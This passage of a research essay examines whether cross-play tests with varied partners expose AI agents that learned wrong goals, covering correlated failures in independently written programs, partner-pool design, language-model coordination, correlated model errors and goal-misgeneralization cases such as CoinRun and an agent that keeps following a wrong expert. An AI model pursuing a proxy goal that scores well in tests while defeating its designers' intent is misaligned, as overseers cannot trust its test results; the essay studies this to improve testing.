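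Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption on 27 programs written by students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from those of a carefully tested reference program.

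Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99 percent of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They failed together on 1,255, about 100 standard deviations more. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Programs written at different universities could still fail on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 2,297 inputs and one Irvine program on 936. If those failures had been independent, both programs would have failed on about two of the same inputs, but they both failed on 325.

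Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a line in two ways, with the angle between them at either 0 or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that testing may catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. They did not blame the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment. Similarly, researchers who drop agents with low self-play scores from a partner pool may remove the odd ones and keep those that share a common habit.

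Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson objected in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed it. Their original conclusion concerned one small program. They claimed that voting may be less reliable than independence would predict, not that it is useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and 48 of these produced a program that passed the 200 tests. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 115 joint failures in a million inputs, but there were 429. Many of the faulty programs used the circle that passes through three points, when the specification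 called for the smallest circle that contains them. In 87 of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that, on 224 programming problems, voting among three or five programs achieved less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30 percent when one model had written all the programs. They also read the code and found that programs with different patterns of failure often had the same underlying fault. Partners that look different in a test may likewise share a weakness.

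More testing also cannot always show that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires. It takes 299 independent passes to show with 95 percent confidence that one failure rate is below 1 percent. Joint failures are rarer than single ones, so measuring their rate takes even more tests.

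Each of these programs ran alone, so the experiments examined shared faults rather than conventions. Still, they show that programs developed separately may not behave independently.

### Sorting a pool into families

Researchers who build partner pools usually vary the random seed, and sometimes the training settings and network design. These changes may not make the partners behave very differently. Wang and colleagues found that Overcooked agents trained with a single method, MEP, learned similar behaviour even when they differed in seed, training settings and network design.

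The cross-play matrix can help to show which partners belong together. *ConventionPlay* proposes a way to train adaptable agents that starts by dividing a population into conventions. It puts two agents in the same group if they get similar scores with the same partners. The three lever-game runs that settled on levers 2, 5 and 5 can serve as an example. Their matrix is

| | Run A (lever 2) | Run B (lever 5) | Run C (lever 5) |
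|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Run B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Run C | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Runs B and C have identical rows, so the three runs contain two conventions. In a real matrix the rows are only roughly alike, and a clustering algorithm groups the most similar ones.

*ConventionPlay* also tries a second method, which looks for a compact description of the whole matrix:

X_ij ≈ Σ_s Z_is w_s Z_js

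Here X_ij is the score agents i and j get together, Z_is measures how strongly agent i belongs to convention s on a scale from 0 to 1, and w_s is the score when both agents follow convention s. In the lever example, two conventions reproduce the matrix exactly. This method assumes any two agents with the same convention are compatible, which is false in a task where one has to lead and the other follow.

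Both methods require the researcher to choose the number of conventions. Statistical checks or knowledge of the task can guide the choice, but the matrix does not determine it. If a pool contains slightly different versions of two broad conventions, one researcher may count two conventions and another five, and their bounds on the failure rate will differ widely.

Once the groups are known, *ConventionPlay* draws training partners by first choosing a convention at random and then an agent that follows it. If 18 of 20 robots swerve right and two swerve left, partners that swerve left still appear in half of the training games. The reason is that how often training finds a convention may not match how common it is among people. This method assumes that a new partner is equally likely to follow any of the conventions, which is a guess, though perhaps a better one than assuming that each convention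 is as common in the world as in the pool. A tester can also use the groups to report a separate score for each convention instead of one average over all partners.

Grouping partners by their cross-play scores can show that a pool contains fewer families than partners, but it cannot detect families missing from the pool. Twenty agents form a single group whether they share a hidden convention or need none. The groups may also have nothing to do with conventions, since agents can score badly together because of unfamiliar states or sabotage.

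### Choosing partners by the response they need

Wang and colleagues tried to build a varied pool from the start. Their toolkit, ZSC-Eval, creates partners with different tastes. Each candidate partner trains on the reward

r_w = r + w · φ

where r is the ordinary reward of the game, φ records events such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and w contains a bonus or penalty for each event. One cook may like to fetch onions, while another avoids serving. At most three events count for any one partner. Keeping the ordinary reward in the sum gives the partner a reason not to sabotage the game. A teammate trains alongside each partner on the ordinary reward alone, and so learns an approximate best response to it, meaning the play that scores highest with that partner.

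Wang and colleagues generated up to 194 candidate partners for a kitchen and selected a small subset by comparing the best response to each candidate. They didn't choose the partners that looked most different, because different partners may need the same response. Two cooks who take different routes to the pot may both need a teammate who brings plates, and an agent that has passed with one of them will probably pass with the other.

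To do this, they counted how often the best response to each partner performs each event, which gives a list of numbers θ_i for each partner i. The matrix K, with entries θ_i · θ_j, describes how similar these lists are. They then searched for a subset of partners whose matrix has a large determinant. The determinant is zero if any list is a linear combination of the others, such as when two lists are identical, so the search favours partners that require different skills. They added earlier, less skilled versions of the selected partners, and tested agents with 20 or 30 partners depending on the kitchen.

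An agent's result with a partner is the agent's score divided by the best response's score. If the agent earns 60 points with a partner and the best response earns 80, the result is 0.75. The final score is the average of the middle half of the results, which makes it more stable but unsuitable for finding rare failures. If an agent fails completely with a tenth of the partners, the average leaves those results out. Wang and colleagues recommend also reporting the spread of results.

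To compare the pool with people, the researchers had 145 participants play with agents from seven training methods in two kitchens. They published rankings of five of the methods and correlated each pool's ranking with the human one. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
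| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Models trained to imitate people | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Pool selected by best responses | 0.90 | 1.00 |

In Counter Circuit, people scored highest with HSP agents and fourth highest with COLE agents. With the self-play partners, COLE agents ranked first and HSP agents fourth, so a developer who relied on those partners would have picked the wrong method. With the selected pool, all five methods ranked in the same order as they did with people.

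With only five methods, swapping two neighbours in a ranking lowers the correlation from 1.00 to 0.90. Ordinary self-play also came last in every ranking, which makes all the pools look better. When ordinary self-play is excluded, the correlation between the self-play partners' ranking and the human one in Counter Circuit is −0.80. The selected pool therefore has a clear advantage in Counter Circuit, but in Coordination Ring it did no better than the models that imitate people.

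The selected pool may also favour HSP because HSP trains its agents with partners made in much the same way as the test partners. In Coordination Ring, HSP ranked above FCP (Fictitious Co-Play) when tested with the pool, but people did better with FCP. HSP's first place in Counter Circuit cannot be due only to this similarity, though, because people also scored highest with HSP there.

A pool chosen for variety is more likely than a random sample to include a partner with which the agent fails. But it doesn't show how common such partners are, so the 14 percent bound does not apply when an agent passes with all 20 partners from such a pool. The pool's variety also depends on which events its designers thought of. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their list had to be made carefully by hand and that these rewards may not fully represent the partners an agent will meet.

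### Language models as partners

In November 2026, Hayler and colleagues found that whether language models from different companies act as independent partners depends on the game. They told the models how cross-play works and asked them to aim for a high score with independently developed partners. In the cat and dog game, where showing the animal guarantees 5 points, many models still used the light and assumed their own reading of it was the natural one. When Gemini 3 Pro clashed with GPT-5.2, Gemini had noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning. It chose "on" for the cat on the grounds that action usually goes with the first option, while GPT-5.2 took "on" as a warning of a dog.

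The results were just as varied when the models wrote programs to play the game. Each of five models wrote six programs.

| Model | Average with its own other programs | Average with other models' programs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −7.50 | 1.20 |

A tester who used only GPT-5.2's programs, however many, would have found them almost perfectly compatible, but they lost points on average with other models' programs. Claude Opus 4.5's programs, by contrast, clashed more with one another than with other companies' programs. A model's programs therefore do not always form one family. They can include both codes, and they can share a code with another company's programs. The averages in the middle column come from only three pairs of programs per model, so the exact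 values are uncertain.

In the miniature version of Hanabi where programs settled on the alphabetical code, the same five models averaged 9.53 when playing with one another, while the safe option scores 8. The five companies' models therefore formed roughly one family in this game, compared with at least two in the cat and dog game.

In another game, players could coordinate on either a lever with a slightly higher payoff or one marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro's programs reliably chose the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5's chose the arrow in all six runs. Other models switched between the two. The models differed here in whether they based their choice on the numbers or the description, which is unrelated to how they read a light.

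Small changes to the prompt or reasoning setting can also move a model from one group to another. When Hayler and colleagues renamed the signals "red light" and "blue light", GPT models that chose their moves directly became more likely to show the animal, while two smaller models became less likely to. Translating the game into German changed the choices again, although the payoffs were the same. Claude Opus 5 never showed the animal at its lowest reasoning setting, but did so 74 percent of the time at its highest. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose only from 6 to 11 percent. A count of families made with one prompt and one reasoning setting may therefore not hold for another.

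A new version of a model can differ from the previous one in the same way. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light, but Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the animal every time in the 20 games it started, which it played with four different partners, including itself. It earned exactly 5 points in each of these games, which is possible only if it always showed the animal.

Hayler and colleagues then gave all the models the same short instructions, which told them to avoid any signal or role that they could replace with an equally good alternative. The averages for the 16 pairings of four models ranged from −1 to 7 without the instructions, but every pairing scored exactly 5 with them. For this game, the instructions made the four models into one family. This was harmless here because showing the animal works with any sensible partner. But a tester who adds the same helpful text to every partner's prompt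 may remove the differences that the pool was supposed to supply.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, they did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random choice. On another with 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected from random choice.

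The agreement can be stronger in specialized fields. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

Such overlap greatly reduces the number of independent opinions in a pool. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked models for rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors. By the formula for partial resemblance, 30 answers from different models count as about 1.65 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found an average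 error correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At 0.77, three models count as about 1.2 independent ones.

Choosing models from different companies gives a test pool less independence than one might expect. Kim and colleagues found that, after controlling for other features, sharing a company raised models' agreement in their mistakes by 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller one. More accurate models also agreed more in their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a Writer model chose the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. A tester counting by company would have treated them as two independent partners, when they were probably equivalent to one.

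*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports much the same for models that judge which of two answers is better. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, 0.40 among several Gemini models, and only 0.07 between leading models and open-weight ones (models that anyone can download). Mixing stronger and weaker models may therefore add more independence than mixing companies, but weaker partners also make more mistakes.

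The evidence is mixed. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks had a correlation of just 0.12. These were the two most accurate models in the study, so good models do not always fail alike. The errors of the other eight models had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs from different models failed together less often than programs from the same model.

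Average correlations can also hide how often all the partners in a pool lack the behaviour that would have exposed the agent. When they all lack it, a perfect pass is misleading. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports a comparable result, in which all 15 leading models in a pool got 6 of 200 hard questions wrong. This was far more often than a standard statistical model predicted from the average correlation between pairs, and the discrepancy remained when the pool included only one model per company. Six questions are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the result suggests that the number of independent partners should not be worked out from pairwise correlations alone.

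Errors in the test cause some of the mistakes that models share. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in a set of more than 12,000 that all 37 models got wrong. In at least one case, the models agreed with one another because the question was flawed. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will seem to share an error, which may explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement.

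### Why models can clash and still share mistakes

Language models make the same mistakes on exams but can't agree on what a light means. These results are compatible because shared mistakes and choices between conventions have different causes. When two conventions are equally good, small influences such as word order decide between them, and these can easily differ from one model to the next. When models share a mistake, usually something about the question makes them more likely to choose one wrong answer than the right one. It may be a difficult step, a common misconception or bad wording, and it pushes all the models towards the same answer.

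Two models can disagree in a game and still make the same mistake. In the cat and dog game, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro disagreed about what the light meant, but both wrongly assumed that a stranger would share their reading. Adding more models that signal this way would add partners that use each code, but none that always shows the animal.

The number of independent partners therefore depends on the failure the tester is looking for. A pool with programs from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro would probably expose an agent that relies on "light on" meaning the cat, but it would not expose one that relies on alphabetical order in miniature Hanabi, because both models' programs rely on it too. Hayler and colleagues measured conventions and the other studies measured errors, so nobody has yet shown how well a low error correlation between two models predicts different conventions. For now, a tester has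 to count the families separately for each kind of behaviour, and a pool of 20 may contain ten independent partners for one kind and only one for another.

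## Which proxy goals does a change of partner expose, and which does it leave hidden?

Even a pool of independent partners can fail to expose a wrong goal. The goal is exposed only if the agent reaches a situation where the wrong goal and the right one lead to different behaviour, and the score reflects that difference. Changing the partner sometimes creates these conditions, but for some proxy goals no partner can.

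### When a proxy goal stays hidden

Let S be the set of situations that an agent reaches during a test. It depends on the partners and on the environments, meaning the maps, objects and starting positions, that the tester chose. For a situation s, let V(s, g) be the measured reward the team can expect from then on if the agent acts on goal g. A proxy goal stays hidden if

|V(s, proxy) − V(s, intended)| ≤ ε for every s in S,

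where ε is a difference small enough for the tester to ignore. The tester can try to break this condition by changing the partners or the environments, which changes S, or by changing the scoring rule, which changes V. A cross-play test changes only the partners.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a similar condition for a single agent. It calls a level, meaning one version of an environment, non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. In the paper's example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that usually lies in the top-left corner. When the cheese is there, a mouse that only wants to reach the corner does as well as one that wants the cheese. A policy that is optimal for the true goal need not be optimal for the proxy. If the cheese lies on the only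 path to the corner, a mouse heading for the corner still collects it, but a mouse that wants cheese has no reason to go on to the corner.

A few situations that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy may not be enough to rule out the proxy, because training and testing both rely on averages. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and a share q of training levels distinguish the two goals. A policy that always follows the proxy loses nothing in the other levels, so its average reward is at most q below the best possible. If q is no larger than ε, training that accepts any policy within ε of the best can end with this one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if distinguishing levels make up a share u of those the agent meets in use, and following the proxy can lose more than C in each, the accepted policy can fall short of the best by more than u × C. The theorem does not show how likely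 this is.

### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two agents work in a warehouse. One fetches goods and puts them on a counter. The other, the agent under test, carries them to the order shelf, which has a red label. During training, the order shelf is always the leftmost shelf. The team earns 1 point for each order that reaches the order shelf, up to 10 per round.

This training could produce any of three agents. The convention-bound agent picks up goods only from the left end of the counter, because its training partners always put them there. The leftmost-shelf agent picks up goods wherever they are and takes them to the leftmost shelf. The agent with the intended goal also picks up goods anywhere, but takes them to the shelf with the red label.

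| Agent | Familiar partner, usual shelf | New partner, usual shelf | Familiar partner, moved shelf | New partner, moved shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention-bound | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Goal is the leftmost shelf | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Intended goal | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A cross-play test provides only the first two columns of scores. Those scores expose the convention-bound agent but are the same for the other two agents. Moving the shelf distinguishes those two, even with a familiar partner, but a test that only moved the shelf would miss the convention-bound agent. The shelf also has to move often enough to change the average noticeably. If it moves in one round out of 100, the leftmost-shelf agent still averages 9.9.

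Zhang and colleagues tested the same four conditions in a foraging game. The game's grid has two goal squares, and two agents earn a reward only if both reach the same square and stay there. All the methods did well with familiar partners and familiar goal squares. Agents trained by ordinary self-play or Fictitious Co-Play failed when the goal squares were in new places. Agents trained in self-play with many different placements coped with new placements but did worse with new partners. When both changed, these agents earned about half as much as agents trained with the paper's own method, which varies both partners and placements during training.

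Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, found a similar pattern in a game where two agents start on opposite sides of an open grid and have to occupy different green squares. Each self-play pair settles on who goes up and who goes down, so agents from different pairs often head for the same square. Fictitious Co-Play agents, which had trained with a varied population, did better with new partners but failed when the green squares and starting positions changed. Changing only the partner would not have revealed that failure.

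Such tests are common. Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers on coordination with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked, and write that almost all of them deal only with the range of partners. Those papers would leave the last two columns of the warehouse table empty.

These two experiments show that agents can succeed with new partners and still fail in new surroundings. They do not show that any agent had learned a wrong goal, because an agent that goes straight to where the goal square used to be gets the same low reward as one that wanders aimlessly.

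### Goals that concern the partner

Some proxy goals are about the partner itself, so changing the partner is the natural way to expose them. The clearest example is a 2022 experiment. Its agent was a small network trained for one kind of game, so the experiment is better evidence of how such a goal can arise than of how often current systems have one.

In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues trained an agent to learn by watching a companion. The agent moves through a simulated landscape with hills, obstacles and several coloured spheres. It earns 1 point for entering a sphere in the right order and loses 1 for entering a wrong one. The right order changes each episode, and the agent has to discover it. With five spheres, an order picked at random has a 1 in 12 chance of being right, even though the reverse order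 also counts. During training, a scripted companion, the expert, visited the spheres in the right order. The expert disappeared at times, so the agent also had to remember the route.

As long as the expert companion is right, the agent gets the same reward for following it as for visiting the spheres in the correct order, so it could have learned either goal.

The agent then coped with experts that moved at different speeds and disappeared at different rates. Although it had never met random noise in the expert's movements during training, it could follow the route and later repeat it with up to 30 percent noise, and could still follow at 50 percent. It also learned from recordings of a human player. Over 1,000 trials, every correct cycle it completed went in the direction the expert had shown, although the opposite direction would have earned just as much reward.

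All these companions were trying to visit the spheres in the right order, so none of them could distinguish the goal of visiting in that order from the goal of following a partner. The difference appeared when the researchers made the expert demonstrate a wrong order. The agent followed it and kept repeating the wrong route after the expert had gone. Shah and colleagues paired the agent with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent kept following and scored far worse than a random policy.

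This agent's following counts as a goal by the behavioural definition that Shah and colleagues use, because it was competent and persistent. The first few errors may have come from the right goal combined with a mistaken belief about the new expert. The agent's experts had always been reliable, so trusting a new one was reasonable. But the agent also received its rewards as an input, and it kept following despite this direct evidence that it was entering the wrong spheres.

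*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, the journal version of the original study, calls the result unsurprising because the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training, and suggests adding noisy experts and experts with different objectives. Partner pools for cross-play tend to have the same gap. Researchers usually want competent partners, and some remove weak ones, as Wolski and colleagues did with half of their Other-Play variants. This makes sense for measuring incompatible conventions, but it removes partners that could expose an agent whose goal is to follow. Such an agent could pass with 299 independently drawn experts and still follow the first wrong companion it meets.

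Pairing two of these agents with each other would not have revealed which goal they had learned either. Neither would know the order, and the agent could not solve the task without an expert, so the pair would probably score badly. A tester could reasonably attribute this to missing information instead of a wrong goal.

The environment also affects how much an agent depends on its partner. In a small flat world with four spheres, an agent first learned to follow its expert partner, then to remember the route, and finally to find the order by trial and error. By the end it did well with or without the expert. When the partner and scoring rule were the same but the worlds grew larger during training, the agent continued to rely on the expert.

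### Goals that concern the environment

In the CoinRun experiment, also from 2022, the coin's position separates the proxy from the intended goal. The game has one player, but adding a second would not expose the proxy if the coin were always at the right-hand end of the level, because "go right" and "get the coin" would lead to the same place whoever the partner was.

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, the training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over to new situations. Otherwise it memorizes sequences of moves and simply fails when something changes. Second, some proxy must correlate with the intended objective in training but not later. The CoinRun agents met both conditions. They trained on 100,000 generated levels with different obstacles and enemies, but the coin was at the end of every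 one. The variety made the agents skilful, but training never rewarded pursuing the coin over reaching the end of the level.

Training with varied partners can have the same effect. It teaches an agent to work with many kinds of partner, which helps to meet the first condition, but it may leave the link between the proxy and the intended goal unchanged. The leftmost-shelf agent would then get better at working with any partner while still bringing goods to the wrong shelf.

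Whether the agent learns the proxy also depends on inductive bias, so the two conditions do not guarantee it. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour proxies that are easier to learn, either because they rely on simpler features or give more frequent feedback. In CoinRun, even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level reached the coin somewhat more often than an agent that ignored it completely would have.

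It is also hard to tell which proxy an agent has learned. In training, the CoinRun agents always finished next to a wall, so they might have been heading for the wall and not simply to the right. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept going in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. However, the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions beside the wall. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had learned different proxies, which fitted the training levels equally well.

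The amount of variation needed to break a proxy differs between tasks. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels made a large difference. Shah and colleagues trained agents with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, and these agents went for the coin even when it was elsewhere. In a maze where the cheese was always in the top-right corner, agents learned to go to that corner. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged it. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

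Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried to correct the maze agent with better feedback instead of different mazes. They had the language model GPT-4 Turbo compare pairs of routes through mazes with randomly placed cheese. They then built a new reward from its preferences and used it for the last third of training in the original mazes. This improved the agent's results with randomly placed cheese for seven of the ten region sizes they tried. It did not help when the cheese had always been in the same spot during training. In those mazes every route to the corner was also a route to the cheese, so even accurate feedback could not penalize the agent for seeking the corner.

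To tell a wrong goal from a loss of skill, Langosco and colleagues ask whether the agent's path is better explained by the pursuit of some goal or by a fixed rule for responding to what is in front of it. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization if the reward is low and the goal explains the path better. In a check on artificial paths through a grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for the path of a policy that had lost its way.

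The method is rarely practical in larger environments, and Langosco and colleagues note that it does not naturally fit systems with several agents. In a team, an agent may end up on the wrong square because its partner blocked the right one, so results like those from the foraging game are hard to interpret without watching what the agents did.

### Goals built into the scoring rule

Changing partners and environments can expose a proxy only if the scoring rule is right. Suppose someone mounted the warehouse sensor that awards points on the wall above the leftmost position instead of on the order shelf. Nobody notices in training, because the order shelf is in that position. When the shelf moves, the leftmost-shelf agent still scores 10 and the agent with the intended goal scores 0, so the tester would keep the first and reject the second.

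This is goal misspecification, because the agent has learned exactly what it was rewarded for. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent with a misspecified reward scores highly while doing something its designers did not want, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on a correct reward. A drop in score can therefore reveal a misgeneralized goal, but it cannot reveal a flawed scoring rule, because every partner test uses the same rule.

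Hanabi's two ways of scoring a lost game provide an example. Suppose a team has 20 points and one life left, and on the last turn a player holds an unknown card with a 10 percent chance of fitting. Discarding a card keeps the 20 points. Under partial scoring, which counts the cards already played, playing the unknown card is worth

0.1 × 21 + 0.9 × 20 = 20.1,

so the gamble is slightly better. Under strict scoring, which gives zero for a lost game, it is worth only 0.1 × 21 = 2.1. If the designers want an agent that protects its lives but train and test it with partial scoring, it will learn to gamble on the last turn, and its cross-play scores will be a little higher for it with every partner.

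A team score can also leave out something the designers care about. Biswas and colleagues found that the score in Overcooked, which counts soups, can hide how little an agent helps its partner. A new partner exposes this problem only if that partner depends on the agent's help.

Tests with people can be an exception, because people have standards of their own, but only if the tester records more than the score. The Hanabi players in the study by Siu and colleagues had a clear preference that the scores did not reflect, and it came out only because the researchers asked them.

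It can be unclear whether the rule or the learned goal is at fault. *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a blog post about the 2022 experiments, discusses a language model that answers a question it should perhaps have refused. The post suggests asking whether the people who rated the model's training answers would have preferred a polite refusal. If so, the model learned the wrong goal from sound feedback; if not, the feedback was flawed. The post predicts that such questions will become harder to answer as systems grow more complicated, because developers will have more difficulty examining all the rewards they gave.

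The reward is most likely to be unreliable in the unusual situations that could separate a proxy from the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume in their proofs that the reward is reliable there, but acknowledge that in practice it may not be. The person who fixed the sensor to the wall had no reason to consider what would happen if the shelf moved, because it never did. A tester who moves the shelf for the first time therefore has to check the sensor as well as the agent.

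### Do varied partners create varied situations?

An agent's partner is part of its surroundings. A new partner may leave onions in odd places, block a corridor or finish a job early, putting the agent in states it has never encountered. A large enough pool of partners might create the situations that expose a proxy, even if the tester never changes the environment. Whether it can depends on what the partners can change.

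In a game from Shah and colleagues, a single agent earns 1 point for each apple it collects and loses 1 when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, and a monster that touches a shielded agent disappears along with the shield. Agents trained in 25-step episodes learned to collect shields, which are useful while monsters remain. When the game ran for 200 steps, these agents kept collecting many shields after the last monster had gone. Agents trained in 100-step episodes switched almost entirely to apples.

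If a second player were very good at getting rid of monsters, the grid might be clear after ten steps, and the shield-collecting agent would then waste the rest of even a short episode. This new partner would expose the proxy as well as a longer episode does, but the team's score would fall only if the partner left some apples uncollected. A partner who gathered them all would hide the agent's mistake.

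Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows the opposite case. An agent in a maze earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good plan, but test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

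Suppose a second player joins the agent in a training maze with 5 keys and 10 chests. Opening a chest removes one chest and one key, so there are still 5 more chests than keys. If the partner hoards keys, the agent finds even fewer of them. No partner can produce a maze with more keys than chests, however it plays. The rules preserve the condition that makes the proxy work, and a larger pool of partners would not change that.

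The same reasoning applies to the other examples. If the warehouse shelves have wheels, a partner might push an empty shelf to the left of the order shelf, and the leftmost-shelf agent would start delivering to the wrong place. If the shelves are bolted to the floor, no partner can do this. In CoinRun, the level generator fixes the coin's position before anyone moves, so a partner can't change it either.

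Partners may also be able to break the link but never do so. Most partners in a cross-play test were trained in the same environment for the same reward. They have learned to create situations where that reward is easy to earn, and the proxy usually works there too. A partner that has always found the order shelf on the left has no reason to move it. Agents from separate training runs may have learned the same proxy, and then both will carry goods to the leftmost shelf and neither will disrupt the other. Adding more partners of this kind adds few new situations to S.

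If only a few partners do something unusual, the average score may hide the effect. Suppose one partner in 50 moves the shelf at the start of the round. The leftmost-shelf agent scores 0 with that partner and 10 with the others, for an average of 9.8. A tester who checks the score with each partner separately will notice the zero, but may blame an incompatible convention. The record of the game would show the agent putting goods on the wrong shelf.

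Varying the environment during training can disrupt some of the same conventions as changing the partner. Jha and colleagues trained agents only with copies of themselves, but moved the green squares and starting positions in every episode. With unfamiliar partners on a new layout, these agents scored 0.931, on a scale where a perfect response to the partner earns 0.955. They probably did well because a rule such as "I go up" stops working when there is often no green square above the agent. Training with varied partners, by contrast, had not prepared the Fictitious Co-Play agents for a new layout. Varied layouts do not always prevent conventions, however. In the foraging game of Zhang and colleagues, agents trained in much the same way still formed conventions and did worse with partners they had not met.

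## How good a model of proxy goals is convention overfitting?

Conventions are easier to study than goals. A researcher can train a hundred Hanabi agents, record how often they misread each other's hints, and compare ways to prevent it. If overfitted conventions and proxy goals are the same kind of failure, that research could also help with agents that have learned the wrong goal.

### The case for the comparison

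Both failures begin with a training task that has more than one best solution. In the lever game, nine levers give the same reward, and in CoinRun, going right earns as much as getting the coin. The reward doesn't distinguish between these solutions, so something else determines which one the agent learns. The agent then looks competent as long as a correlation holds, either between a partner's signal and its meaning or between the coin and the end of the level. A tester can look for either failure before release by breaking the correlation, with a new partner or a moved coin.

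Machine-learning researchers call this situation underspecification. Models trained with different random seeds can get the same test score but behave differently in unfamiliar conditions. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) applies the term to learned goals, and it fits incompatible conventions just as well.

Even so, the comparison between conventions and proxy goals seems to be missing from the published literature. Langosco and colleagues liken goal misgeneralization to supervised models that rely on unreliable features. Hayler and colleagues liken their short coordination instructions to the "constitutions" that some developers write to make AI systems safer. Both comparisons are related, but neither is about whether an agent with an overfitted convention is a good model of one with a wrong goal.

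### Do separate training runs learn the same thing?

Cross-play detects conventions because chance often decides which one a run learns. Ten self-play runs of the lever game will almost certainly not all settle on the same lever. But a proxy goal that the training method favours should appear in nearly every run. Langosco and colleagues report that the agents in each of their experiments showed the same unintended behaviour across several seeds.

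If a share q of all runs learns the proxy and the rest learn the intended goal, the chance that n runs include both kinds is

1 − qⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q at 0.5, ten runs will almost certainly include both. With q at 0.99, the chance is about 10 percent, so a tester who compares the runs will usually find that they agree.

Language models provide some of the best evidence of how much runs vary in practice. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, took BERT, an early language model, and trained it 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final layer. A model can do well on this task with shortcuts, such as answering "yes" whenever the second sentence contains only words from the first. The researchers then tested the models on sentence pairs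 for which such shortcuts give the wrong answer. This table illustrates the types of pairs, and in each example the second sentence does not follow from the first.

| Test | Example | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | – | 84% | 85% | 84% |
| Subject and object swapped | The nurse called the pilot. / The pilot called the nurse. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
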